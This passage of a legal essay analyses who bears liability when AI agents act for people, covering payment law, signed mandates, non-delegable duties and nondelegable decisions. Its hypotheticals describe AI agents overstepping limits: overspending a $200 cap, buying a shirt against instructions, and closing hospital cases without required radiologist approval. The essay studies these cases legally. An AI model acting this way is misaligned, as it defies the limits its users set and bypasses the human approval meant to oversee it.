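Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, and the EU directive on which they are based, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form and by the procedure agreed with their bank. *Financial AI's New Rules*, from BriefGlance, notes that providers must usually refund unauthorised payments unless the customer was grossly negligent.

The bank's terms are therefore very important. If they treat any instruction from a connected AI agent as the customer's consent, the $480 payment is probably authorised, whatever the shopper told the agent. If they require the customer to approve each payment in the bank's app, a ticket payment the shopper never approved lacks consent.

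UK and EU customers can also sometimes claim a refund of a card payment if they authorised it without specifying the exact amount and the seller then took more than they could reasonably have expected. That might help the shopper if the authorisation was the original instruction to the agent, but not if it came at the checkout, where the agent accepted an exact price of $480.

### Signed mandates

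Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a technical standard for recording what a user asked an AI agent to buy. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a shopper who is present approves a "cart mandate" that lists the exact items and price. A shopper who will be away signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price. The agent can complete the purchase if it finds an item that meets those conditions. A cryptographic signature lets the seller and the payment company check who approved the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

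A mandate can prove what the shopper approved, but it cannot prove that the agent understood the shopper's preferences or acted in their interest (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). In Wagman's example, a user asks for a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the limit, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered. There is currently no rule for whether the user, the AI provider, the seller or the payment company should bear the loss.

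A better mandate would have helped this family. Wagman suggests including conditions that require the agent to ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A seller's system can check that condition more easily than it can judge whether a hotel is near enough to the beach, so even carefully written mandates will leave part of the problem unsolved.

The companies involved may also hold accurate records that each show only part of what happened. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and only the AI provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. The retailer may have relied on an access token that the user approved weeks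 earlier for other purposes. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain AI agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment.

A signed mandate can also hurt the shopper. If the software records "under $200" as a limit of $500 and the shopper signs the mandate without looking closely, the signature becomes good evidence against the shopper.

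### Banks and regulators in late 2026

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, it required users to approve every purchase. This mostly avoids the question of whether the agent had authority, because a shopper who clicks "approve" on a $480 ticket has bought it. Wagman expects the requirement to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button".

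Some large banks block or limit other companies' AI agents' access to customers' accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let these agents log in or make transactions, and that JPMorgan Chase said it would block them too. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. The banks also have a commercial reason for caution, because AI agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

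Since 24 November, Wells Fargo's online agreement has treated an AI agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). This clause is probably weaker than it looks, because under the CFPB's commentary no agreement can make a consumer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows, and a bank should not be able to avoid that limit by relabelling the transfer. However, a customer who gave the agent their login may be fully liable under Regulation E anyway. The clause would matter most, but is least likely to be enforceable, after such a customer has told the bank to stop the agent. Regulation E does not protect business customers.

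Bankers and lawyers discussed these disputes in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned company that runs payment networks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York thought AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This seems right for a clear limit like $200, because the provider can build in a check more easily than the shopper can watch every purchase. It seems less justified if the shopper only asked for "a reasonable fare".

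On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' terms to see whether lenders are unfairly trying to hold customers liable for AI agents. The official commentary on trusted users still gives only family members and co-workers as examples. Competition between card companies may give customers some protection. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

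### The $480 ticket

Suppose the shopper gave the AI agent a credit card number, told nobody else about the $200 limit, and notices the charge after the airline's cancellation deadline. The card issuer has paid the airline and now bills the shopper. If the software is the shopper's tool, the shopper made the purchase and owes $480. If the developer counts as the user, it exceeded its actual authority, but the shopper still owes $480 because the shopper had given it the card and had not told the issuer to stop it.

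The shopper could ask for a chargeback, in which the issuer recovers a disputed payment from the seller's bank under the card network's rules. But the airline supplied the ticket the agent ordered, and Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce* notes that the standard reasons for a chargeback were not designed for purchases that were authorised and correctly fulfilled. The airline would probably keep the money unless the card company had promised to cover such mistakes. The shopper could try to recover the extra $280 from the developer, despite the disclaimers in its terms of service.

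The shopper has a much better case if the airline received a signed mandate with a $200 limit, because it could not then reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $480. The commentary's rule about trusted users who overspend appears under the heading "Implied or apparent authority", which suggests that it is meant for limits that outsiders cannot see. If a court accepted this reading, and treated the developer as the user, the shopper would owe at most $50, and perhaps nothing because the agent ordered online. The issuer would then try to recover the $480 from the airline. The shopper would lose this protection from liability by taking the flight, because use that benefits the cardholder is not unauthorised.

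With a debit card, the $480 has already left the shopper's account. The mandate may not help, because the exclusion in Regulation E depends on whether the shopper furnished the card and what the shopper told the bank, not on what the airline knew. The shopper would have to show that the bank had also received the mandate, and persuade a court to treat it as notice that larger payments were unauthorised. Otherwise the shopper loses the full $480. If the shopper never gave the agent the card and the agent used details it found saved on the computer, the exclusion would not apply. The shopper would then lose at most $50, again provided that the developer counts as the person who made the payment.

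Suppose the shopper tells the bank that evening to stop accepting payments from the AI agent, and the agent buys another ticket the next day. Under the rules for trusted users, the shopper is no longer responsible for the agent's purchases beyond any small statutory amount, and the bank bears the loss or tries to recover it from the airline. On a strict tool view, however, the second ticket is also the shopper's own purchase, and telling the bank would make no difference. Courts therefore have good reason to treat the developer as the person making the payments, since otherwise consumers would have less protection from software than from a relative who borrowed the card.

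## Non-delegable duties when the work is done by AI

The law firm Dinsmore (2023) explains that the holder of a non-delegable duty can delegate the work but cannot contract away the legal responsibility. A hospital with such a duty to its patients can delegate most of what it does for them. It may send a scan to an outside radiologist or have software read it, but it remains liable if the reading is careless.

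Software can validly read a scan even when the duty involved is non-delegable, and the dispute is only about who pays if the reading is wrong. Despite the name, then, a non-delegable duty is different from an act that counts in law only if a particular person performs it, such as giving sworn evidence.

### The swimming lesson

The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been careless. An independent contractor had supplied both, so the council responsible for the school was not vicariously liable for either. The lower courts rejected her argument that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and sent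 the case back for a trial of the facts.

Lord Sumption put aside one group of cases, about hazardous work such as digging up a road, which he called "large, varied and anomalous". The others, he found, have five features:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. An existing relationship places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and implies a positive duty to protect the claimant from harm.
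3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty personally or through others.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, and the delegate is exercising the defendant's custody or care of the claimant.
5. The delegate was negligent in performing that very function, not in some collateral respect.

Lady Hale tested the result by imagining three girls who suffer the same injury at different schools. The first attends a fee-paying school, which owes her care under a contract. The second attends a state school that employs its own swimming staff and is vicariously liable for them. The third attends a state school that uses a contractor, and without a non-delegable duty she alone could not sue her school. If that school replaced the lifeguard with a camera system that watches for drowning swimmers, her case would seem just as deserving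 but would be harder to fit within the fifth feature.

### The American categories

Under section 7.06 of the Restatement of Agency, a principal required by contract or law to protect someone cannot avoid liability by delegating that duty. The rule applies whether or not the delegate is a legal agent, which removes one obstacle to applying it to software. But other law determines which duties are non-delegable.

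In *Eylander v. Prologis Targeted U.S. Logistics Fund, LP* (2023), the Washington Supreme Court traced non-delegable duties to statutes, contracts, franchises, charters and the common law. These duties apparently all involve a responsibility "so important to the community" that nobody may pass it on, such as a carrier's duty to transport passengers safely. The duty to keep premises safe is another common example. In a 1955 Washington case, a bank was liable when a customer tripped over a stepladder that a decorating contractor had left in its lobby. A bank whose cleaning robot blocked the lobby would presumably be in a similar position.

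In *Eylander* itself, however, the court held that a warehouse owner had met its duty to protect a worker from obvious dangers by reasonably delegating that duty to his employer. The worker had fallen 30 feet through a skylight while cleaning the roof. His employer, a roofing contractor, held itself out as an expert and had agreed to take sole responsibility for safety. An owner that relied on an AI safety monitor would find this defence harder to use, because software cannot agree to take responsibility and its developer will usually disclaim it in the contract terms.

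Section 427 of the Second Restatement of Torts makes whoever hires a contractor liable if the work involves a special danger that the hirer should have known about and the contractor fails to take reasonable precautions against it. Section 58 of the Third Restatement covers only abnormally dangerous activities, which are not in common usage and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care.

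The New York Appellate Division's *Deitrich v Binghamton Road Electric, LLC* (2026) shows how narrow this category can be. A driver hauling a shed 14 feet wide through roadworks hit a construction worker. The court held, by four votes to one, that the dealer who had hired the haulage company was not liable for the driver's alleged carelessness, because a driver could fail to look and drift out of his lane in any vehicle. On that reasoning, ordinary work does not become inherently dangerous merely because an AI agent does it and sometimes makes mistakes. A company that let an AI agent control blasting would probably be liable, because explosives are dangerous regardless of who or what sets them off.

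### The hospital's diagnostic tool

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left non-delegable duties out of its consultation draft on AI harms, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes, but discussed them in its final statement of July 2026. In its example, an NHS Trust (a public body that runs hospitals) buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. The taskforce reasons that diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the Trust has assumed responsibility for providing (Mandagere, *You could be liable for not using AI*, 2026). According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

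The Trust could then claim a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) warns that the Trust's contract with the developer may limit or exclude this claim. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises hospitals to negotiate robust indemnities, which are promises to cover such losses.

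An indemnity may be worth much more to the Trust than the statutory right to contribution. The Trust can recover a contribution only from someone who is also liable for the patient's injury. A developer that took reasonable care was not negligent, and strict product liability probably does not apply to software supplied without hardware. Unless that developer had promised an indemnity, the Trust would bear the whole loss.

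### When nobody was careless

A careful hospital might buy a well-tested tool from a careful developer, and the tool might still miss an obvious tumour. Lord Sumption's fifth feature requires the delegate to have been negligent. Lady Hale likewise described the duty as one to see that whoever performed it "did so without fault". Software owes no duty of care, so it cannot be negligent, and a court would have to find fault elsewhere or change the test.

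A court could judge the output by the standard of a careful human, asking whether a competent radiologist would have missed the tumour. *Woodland* offers some support for this. Lord Sumption quoted Lord Browne-Wilkinson's earlier opinion that a hospital can be liable for negligent treatment whether or not the member of staff breached a separate duty to the patient. If the delegate need not owe the patient a duty, it may not matter much that software cannot owe one. The important question would be how good the patient's care was. However, Lord Browne-Wilkinson was writing about human staff, so a court would be extending the rule by applying it to software.

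The comparison is awkward when a tool finds tumours that no human could see but misses one that a trainee would notice. Although the tool might do better than the whole department over a year, the hospital owes its duty to each patient, so a court should probably judge each scan separately. Hospitals are already liable when an excellent surgeon makes a careless mistake. The standard may also rise, because the taskforce thinks a radiologist could be negligent for failing to use a highly effective AI system. The tool's output would then need to match that of a careful radiologist who had such a system.

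Treating software like a human delegate would also settle who is responsible for the software's share of the fault in US states that divide damages by fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) gives an example in which people assign 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the law treated the AI as the deployer's employee, the deployer's share would become 55%. If people instead divided the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their own shares, the victim's share would rise to about 12%, and the victim would recover less.

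The court could instead satisfy the requirement of negligence by finding that the developer was careless. Pinsent Masons report the taskforce's view that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. But a developer that sold a tool two years ago is hardly exercising the hospital's care of a patient, as Lord Sumption's fourth feature requires.

English courts have faced a similar problem with ordinary tools. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a fragment flew off a carelessly manufactured metal tool and injured a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that the employer, which had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, was not liable because it had not delegated its duty to the manufacturer. Parliament reversed that result for employees in 1969, but patients have no equivalent statute. The taskforce would presumably reply that reading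 a scan is part of a hospital's service, whereas making a tool is not part of an employer's work. This argument is persuasive if the software makes the diagnosis, but less so if it only sharpens the image for a doctor.

A patient who sues the developer for negligence also has a difficult case to prove. Mandagere notes that courts may judge a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's own breach of duty, such as failing to record a system's inputs, made proof difficult. Even so, the patient would lose if the developer had been careful. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) proposes treating those behind a clinical AI system as a single enterprise, which would reduce the need to apportion blame.

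The simplest solution would be a strict duty, under which the hospital paid whenever the tool's error harmed a patient, but English judges have resisted going that far. *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts* (Foster, 2026) describes the doctrine as one of the common law's tools for imposing strict liability, though for wrongs that other people commit. In *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a builder working on one house damaged the wall it shared with the house next door. Lord Blackburn held that the owner had to see that the builder used reasonable skill and care, but did not have to guarantee that the wall would come to no harm. Lord Sumption also wanted to stop "the exception from eating up the rule" that negligence depends on fault. Under a strict duty, a hospital might have to pay for missing a tumour that no competent radiologist could have found.

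The taskforce's conclusion seems to need the careful-human standard. A careless developer would be enough for its NHS Trust example, because the Trust there is trying to blame the developer. But Mishcon de Reya report a broader conclusion, that a duty-holder is likely to be liable when AI causes harm the duty-holder had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. That conclusion has no exception for a careful developer. To reach it without making the duty strict, a court would have to treat a sufficiently bad output as a failure of care in itself. A defendant would have a respectable argument against this extension, because Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, summarising *Woodland*, still describe the duty as depending on the negligence of whoever did the work.

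### When the AI agent breaks its instructions

Suppose a hospital's AI agent sorts scans and must get a radiologist's approval before closing a case. It closes 40 cases without approval, including one in which the scan shows a tumour. The hospital cannot defend itself by showing that the agent exceeded its authority, because the hospital had a duty to ensure that the patient's scan was read with care. The approval rule was only its chosen way of meeting that duty. The rule may also help the patient's claim, as evidence that a careful person would have sought approval.

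The High Court of Australia took this reasoning much further in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026). A priest had sexually abused a 13-year-old boy in 1969, which the diocese had not authorised. The court held, by five votes to two, that the diocese owed the boy a non-delegable duty and that the priest's crimes breached it. This overturned a long-standing precedent against liability for a delegate's intentional crimes, according to Clyde & Co's *A New Frontier for Institutional Liability* (2026). Sparke Helmore's *High Court expands doctrine of non-delegable duty* reports that the majority nevertheless denied that the duty was a form of strict liability. A deliberate crime against a child in one's care is necessarily also a failure to take care of the child. *Turning the page on Lepore* (Tsacalos, Pattinson and Wong, 2026) notes that UK law also accepts that deliberate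 wrongs can breach such duties. This reasoning suggests that an organisation that owes a non-delegable duty is unlikely to escape liability on the ground that its AI agent acted without asking permission.

A hospital can still argue that the harm had nothing to do with the function it delegated. If the agent that sorts scans used a patient's bank details to buy equipment, the patient might have other claims, but not one for a careless reading of the scan.

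### Who can rely on the duty

Most people who deal with AI agents are not in the deployer's care. The coffee supplier is an independent business, and the cheese importer whose stock spoiled was only the wholesaler's neighbour. The importer's position would be stronger if it had paid a warehouse company to keep the cheese in the company's cold room. The company would then be a bailee, someone who holds another person's goods. Lord Sumption noted that Lord Denning had analysed the duties of paid bailees in similar terms. If the company's AI agent turned off the cooling, the company would probably be liable, subject to any limits in the storage contract.

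Hospitals and schools do not owe these duties for everything they arrange either. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust*, a hospital was not liable for an independent laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the hospital was not treating the patient. The result would presumably be the same if the laboratory had used AI. A school that must provide swimming lessons is responsible if a contractor teaches them carelessly, but a council that only has to arrange transport is not normally responsible for a taxi driver's carelessness.

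### Why the duty encourages escalation

In an ordinary negligence claim, a hospital can defend itself by proving that it took sensible precautions. Under a non-delegable duty, precautions save it money only if they prevent the harm. Suppose its AI agent flags 1,000 doubtful scans a year, and a radiologist can check each one for £20. If the checks prevent one £100,000 claim every two years, the hospital spends £20,000 a year and saves £50,000 a year on average.

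The duty also removes a reason to avoid controlling a delegate. *Beyond Master-Servant* argues that making firms liable for employees but not for independent contractors discourages them from controlling the people who work for them, even when control is the efficient way to prevent harm. A hospital cannot avoid liability by leaving an AI agent unsupervised, because it is liable either way. Doing so may even lose it money, because a court that divides the loss under the 1978 Act considers how far each party was responsible. A hospital that had ignored the agent's requests for approval could expect to recover less from the developer.

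These savings depend on the reviewer having time to think. Blycha and colleagues warn that professionals can become responsible for the output of a system the law expects them to use but they have limited capacity to supervise. They propose that the professional discharge the duty before the AI agent acts, by setting its limits and deciding the cases it escalates. A radiologist who has to approve 900 scans in an afternoon will catch few errors, and the hospital will pay for the ones missed. The hospital would do better to have the agent escalate the 30 most doubtful scans, provided it has tested whether the agent can identify them.

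## Decisions the law does not let people delegate

Under section 3.04(3) of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent's performance of an act that cannot be delegated does not count as the principal's. If a company's directors had software approve a merger, the merger would not be approved, however good its terms. A hospital, by contrast, may have software read its scans and itself pay for any mistakes.

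Section 3.04(3) leaves other law to identify these acts. The rules come from fields as different as family law and health insurance, and they rest on about five reasons: trust in a particular person, the seriousness of the choice, the legitimacy of an office, the need for someone to answer for the result, and the affected person's claim to be heard. Many of the rules rest on more than one of these reasons.

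### People chosen for their judgement

The Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* means that a delegate may not delegate. Someone who hires a particular broker is relying on that broker's judgement and has not agreed to rely on anyone the broker appoints. Under section 3.15(2) of the Restatement, a legal agent therefore needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent. Without it, the appointee's deals do not bind the principal unless the principal ratifies them. The maxim is a default rule, because the principal can permit delegation in advance.

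The Restatement defines a subagent as a person, so a human buyer who hands the job to an AI agent without telling the employer has not appointed a subagent. But the employer wanted that buyer's judgement, which software does not supply any more than another person would. A court would probably ask whether the buyer's instructions allowed the use of such software.

Trust law has moved a long way from the maxim. US trustees once had to do personally whatever they could reasonably be expected to do. Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted, lets them delegate anything that a prudent trustee with similar skills could properly delegate. They must choose the delegate and set the terms carefully, and review the delegate's work periodically. Trustees who do this are not liable for the delegate's mistakes, but otherwise they may have to pay for the loss.

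Under England's Trustee Act 2000, trustees can delegate the management of investments, but not the decision whether or how to distribute the trust's assets, unless the trust deed allows it. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), the trustees had informally left that decision to the man who set up the trust. For years they had signed whatever documents he put in front of them, without realising that they had any choice. The court set aside the resulting transfers because the trustees had never considered whether to make them.

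### Choices that are hard to undo

*Personal Delegations* (Boni-Saenz, 2013) explains that most US states do not let anyone make a will for another person. A will takes effect at death, when its maker can no longer correct it. If a legal agent signs a will for someone on the agent's own initiative, it is void, and the property passes under an earlier will or the rules for people who die without one.

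Others can still help a person make a will. In *Estate of Garrett*, a 2003 Arkansas case, a dying man had given his brother a power of attorney, a document authorising the brother to act for him. A daughter who was left very little argued that the brother had really made the will. The court agreed that a power of attorney could not cover making a will, but it upheld the will because the brother had only relayed the dying man's wishes from the hospital to a lawyer.

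Some legal systems make an exception for people who have lost the capacity to make a will. England's Court of Protection can authorise a will for them. In the US, the Uniform Probate Code has since 1998 let court-appointed conservators make a will for them with a judge's approval, though Boni-Saenz found that only five states had followed it.

Marriage also requires personal consent. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody can consent to marriage on behalf of someone who lacks capacity. A few places allow a stand-in at the ceremony. Montana allows one if either member of the couple lives there or is on active military service, but the absent person must have agreed to the marriage. The stand-in says the words but does not choose the spouse. A marriage can be annulled if one party never consented to it.

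Most US states that have considered the question do not let a guardian file for divorce on behalf of an incapacitated spouse. In *Worthy v. Worthy* (Georgia, 1867), a father sought a divorce for his daughter, who was in an asylum, alleging that her husband had committed adultery. The court refused because nobody could know whether she would have wanted the divorce.

Boni-Saenz objects that this reasoning "confuses nondelegation for nondecision". If the daughter could not decide and nobody could decide for her, she stayed married whatever she would have wanted. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2012, finding no difference in kind between divorce and refusing life support. Relatives make most medical decisions for incapacitated patients without going to court, although many states require strong evidence of the patient's earlier wishes before a guardian can end life-sustaining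 treatment.

A decision's seriousness alone therefore does not make it nondelegable. The case for requiring a person to decide personally is strongest when they can still do so, and Boni-Saenz's objection gives little support to a deployer who is merely busy or asleep.

The law often lets people delegate serious decisions about property, but only in express words. Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) enacts a model statute that many states have adopted. Under section 201, a power of attorney that covers everything in general terms does not let its holder make gifts, create or change a trust, change who will receive an annuity, or pass the authority to someone else. The document must grant each of these powers expressly, although Michigan also accepts a court order. The rule exists because such acts can give away the principal's property or upset plans for it after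 death.

In a case that reached the Court of Appeals of Iowa (2014), a man had used a power of attorney to change the beneficiaries of his mother-in-law's annuity, giving himself 10%. The insurer paid the $249,093.63 to the estate's lawyer to hold in trust. The trial court cancelled the man's share, and he did not contest the cancellation. The court also found that nothing in the power of attorney let him change the beneficiaries.

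Clients have similar protection from their lawyers. Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states follow closely, reserves the decision to settle a case for the client. A client can authorise the lawyer in advance to accept any offer above a set amount, such as $50,000, and can withdraw that authority later. If a lawyer settles without permission, many US courts will not hold the client to the deal unless the client led the other side to think the lawyer had authority. The lawyer may also face discipline. English law gives the other side more protection. In *Waugh v HB Clifford* (1982), the Court of Appeal held a building company to a settlement that its solicitors had made against its wishes, because solicitors conducting a case normally have apparent authority to settle it.

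Rule 1.2 also reserves the plea in a criminal case for the client, and courts are stricter about this decision. Before accepting a guilty plea, a federal judge must normally question the defendant personally in open court. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), a man accused of three murders insisted that he was innocent, but his lawyer told the jury that his client had committed them, hoping to avoid a death sentence. The US Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the choice to admit guilt belonged to the client, even though the lawyer's strategy may well have been the better one. The Court did not ask whether that strategy had made the outcome worse.

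Congress took a similar position on nuclear weapons in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use the weapons. The provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

### Elections, boards and courts

US states do not let voters appoint someone to choose for them in public elections. Casting another person's ballot is generally a crime, and officials can reject the ballot. Federal law lets a voter who is blind, disabled or unable to read choose a helper, as long as the helper does not represent the voter's employer or union. Britain, however, lets voters who cannot reach a polling station appoint another registered voter as a proxy.

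Shareholders, unlike voters in public elections, routinely appoint proxies, and section 3.12 of the Restatement provides for irrevocable ones. Shares are property, and their owner can usually let someone else exercise the rights that come with them. A public vote helps decide who may govern, and the result is legitimate only if the people entitled to choose have done so.

A company's directors have a similar claim to make its largest decisions, because the shareholders elected them. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, part of the company law that governs many large US businesses, requires every director to be a natural person, so software cannot be one. It lets others run the business under the board's direction, but in companies formed since July 1996, board committees cannot approve most matters that require a shareholder vote under the statute, generally including mergers. Delaware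 Code's *§ 251. Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* requires the board itself to adopt a resolution approving the merger agreement.

In *Sjunde AP-fonden v. Activision Blizzard, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a shareholder's claim that the board of Activision, a games company, had not validly approved its merger with Microsoft. The board had approved a draft agreement in January 2022 that had placeholders for the price and Activision's name. The draft referred 45 times to a disclosure letter that lawyers were still writing. The board also left a committee of three directors to settle what dividends Activision could pay before the deal closed.

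The judge held that the statute required the board to approve at least an essentially complete agreement, not just "the gist of the merger". Earlier Delaware decisions had invalidated mergers, one because the board had never met to approve it and another because the price depended on an investment banker's later analysis. Companies and their lawyers objected to the ruling, saying that boards often approve unfinished drafts. Within months, Delaware's legislature allowed boards to approve agreements in "substantially final form", but it did not let anyone else approve them.

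Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, argues that directors must "own" their decisions. Shareholders did not vote for an alternative decision-maker, even if it is more capable than the board. In return for this ownership, courts trust directors and usually do not hold them liable for honest decisions that turn out badly. A board abdicates if it commits to following whatever an AI recommends, just as it would if the recommendations came from a human.

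Langenbucher argues that directors do not have to be able to explain a model's reasoning in order to use it. Suppose a drug company's board is deciding whether to fund research into protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The board needs to know how reliable the predictions are and what it would cost to check them, but not how AlphaFold produced them. It still makes the investment decision itself.

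A bank's board has less discretion when it installs an AI model to decide who gets credit, because the law forbids discrimination. A model that isn't given an applicant's sex may still infer it from a first name. Langenbucher proposes that courts look most closely at decisions where the law gives the board little discretion and the board relied heavily on outside help.

Boards may still get help with any decision. Langenbucher (2024) notes in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that directors sometimes must seek expert support. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts, though the statute refers to a "person", a word that does not easily cover software. Germany's highest civil court held in 2011 that directors must also check whether an expert's advice is plausible.

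It can be hard to tell a board that agreed with 50 of an AI's recommendations from one that approved them without thinking. *Directors ‘should be liable’ for AI boardroom use* (Hinks, 2026) reports a proposal by Maria Lucia Passador and Maria Lillà Montagnani to protect only directors who can show that they understood the AI's role and documented why they relied on it. That would help, although a board could also have software write those reasons.

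Judges also cannot informally pass their office to someone else. In *Gomez v. United States* (1989), a magistrate had presided over jury selection in a serious criminal trial over the defendants' objections. The US Supreme Court held that Congress had not allowed district judges to assign magistrates this task without the defendant's consent. It reversed the convictions without asking whether the magistrate had done the job badly. Two years later, the court allowed the practice if the defendant agrees.

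Judges' staff may research cases and draft opinions, but the ruling is still the judge's own. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings containing serious errors and later explained that members of their staff had used AI to prepare them. The judges replaced the rulings and did not blame the software.

### Someone to answer for the decision

*Appointment Of Agent For Illegal Purposes*, a section of an old US textbook on the Chest of Books site, lists official duties among the acts that public policy makes "inherently personal". For this reason, English courts hold public bodies to the maxim that a delegate may not delegate. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), a local board delegated its power to discipline dock workers to a committee, which dismissed one. The House of Lords held that the dismissal had no legal effect.

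Government departments could not function if ministers had to take every decision personally. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a senior official signed a wartime notice taking over a food factory, and the owners objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal held that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, because the minister answers for it to Parliament, which means that the minister has not delegated it.

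The *Carltona* rule does not apply when legislation requires the minister to consider a matter personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention without trial in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the detention order, and the Secretary of State had not considered it personally. The court relied on the wording of the legislation and the seriousness of locking someone up without trial.

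US courts usually let federal agencies delegate decisions to their own staff, but require clear permission from Congress before agencies delegate them to anyone else, since accountability may otherwise become blurred. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal communications regulator had let state regulators decide which parts of their networks telephone companies must share with rivals, and a federal appeals court overturned that delegation. Outsiders may still gather facts and give advice.

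In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether an official has to think about a decision for it to exist. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. He asked the office to waive the interest. An official typed details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

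The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and it waived only a small part of the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains Pintarich's argument that the letter had used up the power to decide, so the tax office could not decide again.

All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because a decision required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than A$75,000. Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal.

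Justice Kerr dissented. An authorised official had meant to send a letter about this request, and nothing warned the taxpayer that the letter was a mistake. Kerr thought that letting officials disown such letters by pointing to their private intentions would undermine administrative law. He also worried about the bank, which might not have lent the money if it had known the truth.

Kerr's view seems better for letters that an authorised official chooses to send. In *Bockhorst*, a US court made an insurer stand by its computer's mistake, and it is hard to see why a tax office should benefit from its own carelessness. The majority had a reason to require officials to think about the decision, since the statute gave them discretion, but it could have protected public revenue by letting the tax office correct genuine errors through a formal process.

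*Pintarich* does not prevent legislatures from letting machines make decisions. Kerr pointed to an Australian statute on business names under which a computer program's decision counts as the agency's. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 similarly allows decisions by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", so a named official still answers for the machine.

### The person on the receiving end

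The US Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear." The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum charges for livestock traders, who complained that he had never considered their evidence. The court accepted that assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it himself. But when the case returned in 1941, the court said the traders should not have been allowed to question him about how he reached his decision. It may therefore be hard to catch an official who signs a decision without reading the evidence.

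Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A business may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if legislation allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A business that breaks the rule may owe compensation and faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

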